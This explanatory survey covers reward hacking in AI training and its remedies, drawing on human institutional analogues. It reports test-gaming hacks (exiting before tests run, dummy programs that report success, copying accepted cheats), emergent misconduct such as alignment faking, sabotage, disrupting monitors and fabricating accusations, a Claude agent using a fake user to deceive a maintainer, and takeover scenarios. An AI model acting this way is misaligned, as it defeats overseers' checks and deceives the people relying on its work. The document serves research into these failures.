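A shortcut that satisfies a fixed rubric earns reward at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, a different group from the one behind *Rubric Armor* tried to make such shortcuts less reliable (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At each step, they removed a random part of each rubric before calculating the reward. All responses to the same prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, so that none could win by getting an easier list.

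They trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a cheap language model as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another developer, which cost 20 times as much, used the full rubrics to grade answers to a separate set of questions. Its grades didn't affect the reward, so they served as the audit measure. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score on the medical questions peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising.

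The next table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, with eight billion parameters.

| Criteria removed | Medical: peak | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science questions, the score fell from its peak by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 points when dropout removed half the criteria. Stopping at the peak would have given better results than training longer with dropout, but the developer would need something like the stronger judge to know when to stop. Where correct answers exist, including a few of them in the reward is probably a better defense, because it kept accuracy stable in the long mathematics runs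 by Rentschler and Roberts.

The method needs no extra calls to the judge and only a small change to the code. It can fail in two ways:

- If too many criteria are missing, the rest no longer cover what makes an answer good. Removing about 60 percent gave a medical average of 27.7 percent, slightly worse than removing none.
- If several criteria ask for nearly the same thing, one of them will often remain. In a rubric about a childhood elbow injury, one criterion required the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and another asked for an explanation that mentioned it. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of removal, both disappear only 25 percent of the time.

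Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also grouped similar criteria and removed the criteria in each group together. This raised the scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The smaller gains are uncertain because most results come from a single training run. The researchers repeated only the runs for the four-billion-parameter model on medical questions. With half the criteria removed independently, one run averaged 26.2 percent and the other 23.1, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2. The main comparison used the better run, so the reported gain of 3 points could easily be luck. The 7-point gain on science questions with the largest model is more convincing, but it also comes from one run.

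### Keeping the scoring secret

Evaluators can also hide how they will calculate the score. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an agent who has two tasks and does not know in advance how much each will count. In the model, this uncertainty makes the agent divide effort more evenly between the tasks, but also exposes the agent to more risk.

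An example with invented numbers shows why. A worker has ten hours and can produce one unit an hour on task A or 0.9 units an hour on task B. If the employer announces a payment of $10 for every unit, the worker earns $100 by doing only A and $95 by dividing the time equally, so B gets no attention. Suppose instead that the employer will toss a coin after the work is finished to decide which task pays $20 a unit and which pays nothing. The worker then earns either $200 or nothing by doing only A, and either $100 or $90 by dividing the time equally. A worker who dislikes risk will divide the time, even though this pays $5 less on average.

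This form of secrecy works because the worker dislikes risk. Someone who cared only about the average payment would still do only A. It is therefore doubtful that the argument applies to AI training, which generally strengthens whatever earns more reward on average. In a simplified analysis of their own method, Yang, Guo and colleagues found that hiding criteria at random only rescales the average training signal. Any benefit would then have to come from the added noise, which is greatest for responses that depend on a single criterion. They offer this explanation only as an intuition.

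The notices in Ecuador allow a rough comparison of secrecy and disclosure. In the first round, about 2008 returns, the tax authority told firms that their declared revenue was too low but not by how much. In the next two rounds, it gave them the figure it had calculated.

| | Amount withheld | Amount given |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue added per dollar missing, among firms that raised revenue | 36 cents | 93 cents |
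| Amended returns that matched the authority's figure exactly | 6% | 35–39% |

When the authority withheld the amount, firms declared less additional revenue, but the authority learned more about them. Its figure was usually a minimum because it left out most cash sales, so a firm that declared less than the figure was probably still hiding revenue. A firm that knew the figure could match it exactly and keep any other revenue hidden. Carrillo and colleagues did not assign the notices at random, and the rounds differed in their dates and in how the authority selected firms, so secrecy may not explain the whole difference. Whether or not firms were told the amount, they offset nearly all the newly declared revenue by declaring higher costs.

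Secrecy has other drawbacks. People cannot prepare for or challenge a standard they do not know, and in Lazear's model, pupils who find learning hard may give up if they do not know what the exam will cover. Secrets also leak, and a language model can learn during training which outputs score well even if nobody describes the scoring to it. An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by announcing the skills it will test and hiding only the particular questions, provided it keeps writing new ones.

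### Instructions, warnings and shared records

Telling agents not to cheat takes almost no effort, but even an explicit ban did not completely stop hacking in Roth and colleagues' games. Penalizing visible signs of cheating during training can teach a model to hide its cheating.

A ban on cheating can also become much less effective when agents see that cheating works. Vaid gave agents problems from ImpossibleBench that each had one faulty visible test, with instructions that forbade writing code to fit particular tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid had fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before it began.

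Telling agents the acceptance rule contributed to the cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Of the 68 team agents that were not told this and had an empty record, 4 cheated. A developer might add such a sentence just to explain how submissions work.

Rejecting cheats did little to stop them from spreading, even though an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat looks like permission to copy it. Rejection removes that permission but leaves the method visible. Vaid did not test whether also deleting the code would stop the spread.

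Vaid tried several other remedies, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Remedy | Model | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that an audit reversed the acceptance | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |
| Admit that the visible test is faulty | GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 81% |
| Admit that the visible test is faulty | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| State that the record is for information only | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 80% |
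| An honest agent posts a warning in the team chat, with the cheat not marked as accepted | GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 21% |

Warnings worked better before a cheat had been accepted. In another experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82 percent after the same warning about an accepted one. When the cheat was unlabeled, a second warning reduced cheating further. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Placement also mattered. When a note appeared above an honest agent's code, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

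Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. This prevents false acceptance, but the evaluator has to write reliable tests and keep them hidden. Hidden tests would not remove cheats that agents have already seen, but replacing the agents may help. After an agent had seen a cheat accepted, the rate of cheating on a new problem was 70 percent when that agent continued and 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. However, the new agent lacks any useful context the notes leave out.

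Some models may need these measures less than others. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But every experiment used programming problems with one faulty test, so the result does not show how it would respond to a different shortcut.

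## How far the evidence carries over to AI models and to catastrophic risk

A finding about teachers or hospitals applies to language models only if its cause is also present in training. For example, teachers who handle students' answer sheets and coding agents that can edit their tests can both change the record that decides their score. Rates don't carry over even when the cause does, so cheating in 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's classrooms is no reason to expect the same rate from a model.

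### A general account of proxy failure

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) proposes that one mechanism, *proxy failure*, underlies Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and similar cases in biology. It opens with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid for dead rats and later for tails alone. Rats without tails soon appeared, perhaps because catchers had let them go to breed, and some residents farmed rats for the bounty. When the program ended, people released the now worthless rats, and the population surged.

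In this account, a pressure toward failure arises when rewards or selection depend on the proxy and some ways of raising the proxy don't serve the goal equally well. Some actions serve only the goal, some serve both, and some raise only the proxy. An official who rewards the proxy to encourage actions that serve both also rewards those that raise only the proxy, which often take fewer resources. This can happen without anyone intending it. John and colleagues apply the same scheme to addictive drugs, which raise a chemical signal that the brain uses as an estimate of value.

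This pressure does not have to end in failure. Grades may rank pupils correctly even if they inflate everywhere, some signals cannot be faked, and a firm that keeps rewarding useless work may lose to competitors.

The journal published the article with commentaries from other researchers. One commentator called the analysis important but objected to using words such as "goal" and "agent" for brains and animals, and proposed treating proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems in general. Another disputed the Hanoi story, arguing that French sewers had given the rats an ideal home and that the count of dead rats was not to blame. This commentator thought the deeper mistake was to treat any one proxy as the definitive expression of an idea. The objection is a fair warning about anecdotes, since the rats might have multiplied without any bounty.

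Another weakness is that the theory predicts pressure to exploit a proxy, but not how strong that pressure will be. If a proxy holds up, people can always credit some constraint. John and colleagues also suggest that more complex systems are more prone to failure, but acknowledge that this still needs rigorous testing. The theory can therefore help evaluators decide where to look, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much exploitation there will be.

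Researchers have observed both conditions directly in language models, so they don't need evidence from hospitals to establish that models exploit their tests. The institutional studies are more useful for what AI research has had little time to observe, such as how well a repaired evaluation holds up over several years.

### How models differ from institutions

Training strengthens whatever scored well, so a model can learn to cheat without any motive to cheat. Some hospital managers reported honestly even though it hurt them. An algorithm that follows only the reward won't do that, which makes exploitation more likely in models. However, training can only strengthen behavior the model has tried, so a model won't learn a hack it never tries. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, mention that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty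 getting Claude to discover hacks without hints, although their own two models found them fairly easily. This protection weakens as models get better at planning. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, models mostly found early hacks by accident during random exploration, while later models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then choose the exploit.

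Copies of a model also behave much more alike than teachers do. If each of 1,000 teachers independently has a 5 percent chance of cheating, about 50 classes will have false scores, and the number will rarely be below 36 or above 64. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has learned a shortcut for a certain kind of task, and 1,000 copies are doing such tasks. The expected number of false results is again 50, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. Real copies vary more than this, because models produce text partly at random. The similarity makes failures larger but also easier to find. An inspector who checks 20 of the classes has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one cheat, but could find a shared shortcut by checking a single copy under the conditions that trigger it.

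Models face no job loss, prosecution or professional shame. In Schweitzer and colleagues' word game, something besides the risk of a penalty seemed to restrain the students from bigger lies. The absence of that restraint in models suggests they will exploit their evaluations more. But fear for their jobs also drove English managers to game their targets, and threats in a prompt made little difference to the agents in Roth and colleagues' games. Training can also restrain models, since some current ones cheat in under 1 percent of runs. The absence of shame is therefore weak evidence about how much any particular model will cheat.

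Unlike education ministries, developers can also run a test thousands of times, restore an earlier version of the model and train it again. This makes flaws much easier to fix, but the same repetition gives the model thousands of chances to find a loophole during training. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed overoptimization, but the gains shrank with each round.

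### Whether reward hacking spreads to other misconduct

Jacob and Levitt could not tell whether teachers who altered answer sheets became less honest in other ways. AI researchers can test the equivalent question in a model by training it on one kind of misconduct and looking for others. They call the spread from one kind to others *emergent misalignment*, a term from a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

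Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of harmless reward hacking, many of which had nothing to do with computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, the models then hacked unfamiliar tasks, sometimes more seriously than in the examples, though only some misbehaved in other ways.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came closer to commercial practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They described several hacks to a model, either in its prompt or in invented documents added to its training data, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training. One hack ended the program before any test ran, which the scorer counted as a pass. Models that learned to hack also pretended to accept their training while preserving other aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged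 work.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how well two of the remedies worked. Ordinary safety training with human feedback removed the misconduct in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The other remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model still hacked, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. The proposed explanation is that models have learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission breaks this association.

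Attempts to reproduce these results have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with models that anyone can download. Some of their most misaligned runs gave these results:

| Model | Source of knowledge about hacks | Average over six tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
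|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |

In the last test, the model works for a trading firm that will expand its AI program if one more human manager breaks the rules, and the model can fabricate the violation. A single test accounts for most of the average in four of the five rows. The Olmo 7B result in the fourth row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a copy trained with the hacks disabled became slightly more prone to misconduct too.

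Golechha and colleagues also found that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model led some models to hack while describing an honest attempt in their written reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the hacking.

Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated the result more clearly in *Shallow Beliefs*, where they trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. Runs that learned to hack scored 0.25 to 0.36 on a combined measure of misconduct. Inoculation prompting lowered the score to about the level of models that had never hacked. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from the same remedy, so its success seems to depend on the model or the training setup.

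The researchers also tried to inoculate the model in advance with about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model's answers then favored reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to hack, it scored 0.37 to 0.55, worse than without the documents. A developer who relied on the model's stated views would have wrongly concluded that the inoculation had worked.

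Yudelson and Ivanov found that hacking led to almost no wider misconduct. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks without telling them about any hacks. Both models became frequent hackers, and one replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Yet their misconduct scores stayed near zero on the six tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues, except on one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Telling the models that hacking was evil while training rewarded it made no difference. Both models were capable of wider misconduct, since they developed it when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them on examples of insecure code instead. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that varied tasks teach a collection of tricks rather than a bad character, or that documents about reward hacking link hacking to a character trait in the model. They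 concede that longer or better training might have given a different result.

Hacking can therefore spread to unrelated misconduct, but this is far from inevitable. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a possible early warning sign. A signal of proxy-seeking, measured on coding problems during training, accounted for 77 percent of the variation in later tests of unrelated misconduct, and it began to rise about 45 training steps before the misconduct did. Both increases could have a common cause, so the signal still needs testing on runs where hacking does not spread.

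Remedies can also hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 80 percent ordinary answers and 20 percent insecure code. It gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 22.3 percent of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as computer code. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. After GPT-4.1 had learned from its own inoculated answers, repeating the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time. These models learned from examples and not by reinforcement learning, where the effect may be smaller. Even so, anyone checking a repaired model should include tests that resemble the training in which it learned to cheat.

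### From work nobody can assess to catastrophe

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, connected the weakness of proxies with catastrophe in *What failure looks like*, an essay from March 2019. It describes two ways for things to go wrong. In the slow one, machine learning makes society much better at getting what it can measure, and the things it can't measure suffer. In the sudden one, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually dominate and cause a breakdown. Together with Christiano's later remarks, the argument has roughly six steps:

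1. People reward AI systems for work that they cannot assess well. This already happens, and the studies of hurried raters show how easily such assessments go wrong.
2. Training then favors work that looks good over work that is good. Experiments have produced this effect. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* blames much of the misconduct of current models on poor grading of tasks that are hard to check, and judges that inoculation prompting and similar remedies have not overcome it in practice.
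3. Some systems begin to pursue scores or influence well beyond the task. The evidence is the mixed record on emergent misalignment, which includes fabricated accusations in fictional offices but no lasting drive for power.
4. Tests and further training fail to reveal or remove this. Models can recognize some tests, and some remedies leave misconduct that only certain prompts trigger. Nobody has shown that a dangerous model would pass every test.
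5. People delegate so much that they cannot take it back. This is a forecast. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once AI systems do the work of 100 billion employees, people have no alternative to them, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.
6. AI systems become able to overpower human institutions, and some of them do so. This too is a forecast.

The slow scenario does not need steps 3 and 6. A society could lose control over what matters through systems that never seek power, just as a health service could meet every waiting-time target while its unmeasured care got worse. Evidence against emergent misalignment therefore weakens the second scenario much more than the slow one.

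Christiano returned to the subject in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he was the speaker. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the following week, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and higher if developers take no precautions that would slow them down.

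These are personal judgments, and much of the urgency comes from a forecast about AI capability. Christiano told Patel that there may be a one-in-three chance of AI much better than people at almost everything within a year. In an earlier conversation with AI Impacts, he guessed that failure to align AI would make the future about 10 percent worse in expectation, and called the number more or less random. That guess was about lost value, so comparing it with an estimate of the chance of a takeover would not show how much his view has changed.

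The lectures also drew on observed behavior. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's example of a Claude agent that, in a safety evaluation earlier in the year, posted malicious code to a real software site and then created a second, fake user to persuade the maintainer that the code was reasonable. This is good evidence that an agent will deceive people to complete a task, but much weaker evidence for step 3, because the agent was still pursuing the task it had been given.

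### The case for treating it as an engineering fault

The main reply is that reward hacking comes from faulty environments and grading, which engineers can repair. The best support for this is that developers have already made such repairs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent had to fix a software bug. Some agents instead downloaded a later version of the software that already contained the fix. The developers closed these leaks and set a separate "hack agent" to search for more. They repaired what it found and repeated the search until the hack agent could no longer exploit any of the environments.

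*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes repairs on a larger scale. The developers audited their environments before training, but the environments were tested more severely once increasingly capable teams of agents began to pursue the reward. The developers merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during the run, whereas an exam board cannot correct its papers while pupils are sitting them. Some fixes were for broken tasks, such as problems with no instructions, so the figure is not a count of loopholes.

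A search that finds no exploits doesn't prove that none remain. Suppose an exploit turns up once in 10,000 attempts. A hack agent that makes 1,000 attempts will miss it about 90 percent of the time, while a training run with a million attempts will encounter it about 100 times and reward it each time. *Avalon-M1* lists a MiMo coding environment among those that leaked, because it contained finished solutions that the agents could reach. If that environment had already passed the hack agent's search, it would be an example of an exploit that the search missed.

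The reply is most convincing for tasks with a reliable check, such as those in Thaman's benchmark, where hardening removed most exploits. It is least convincing for work that nobody can assess, because someone has to recognize bad work before anyone can repair the exploit behind it. Christiano accepts part of the reply. According to Patel's summary, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The disagreement is largely about whether researchers will find repairs that still work when models become more capable than the people checking them.

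The engineering view would be supported if exploit rates kept falling in more capable models, as measured by new attackers who had no part in the repairs, and if emergent misalignment remained rare in realistic training, including on prompts that resemble the tasks where the model had learned to hack. Evidence against the view would include stronger attackers regularly finding exploits in environments where weaker ones had found none, or cheating falling on checkable tasks while evaluators still approved wrong work on other tasks.

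Developers could test the last possibility with problems whose answers experts have spent weeks establishing. They would train successive models using only a quick grader, fix every exploit they could find without the experts' answers, and then use those answers to count the wrong solutions that the grader still passed. If that count fell from one generation to the next, the fixes would be keeping up with the models' growing capability. If it rose while the known exploits disappeared, the fixes would mainly be removing the cheating that people can see.
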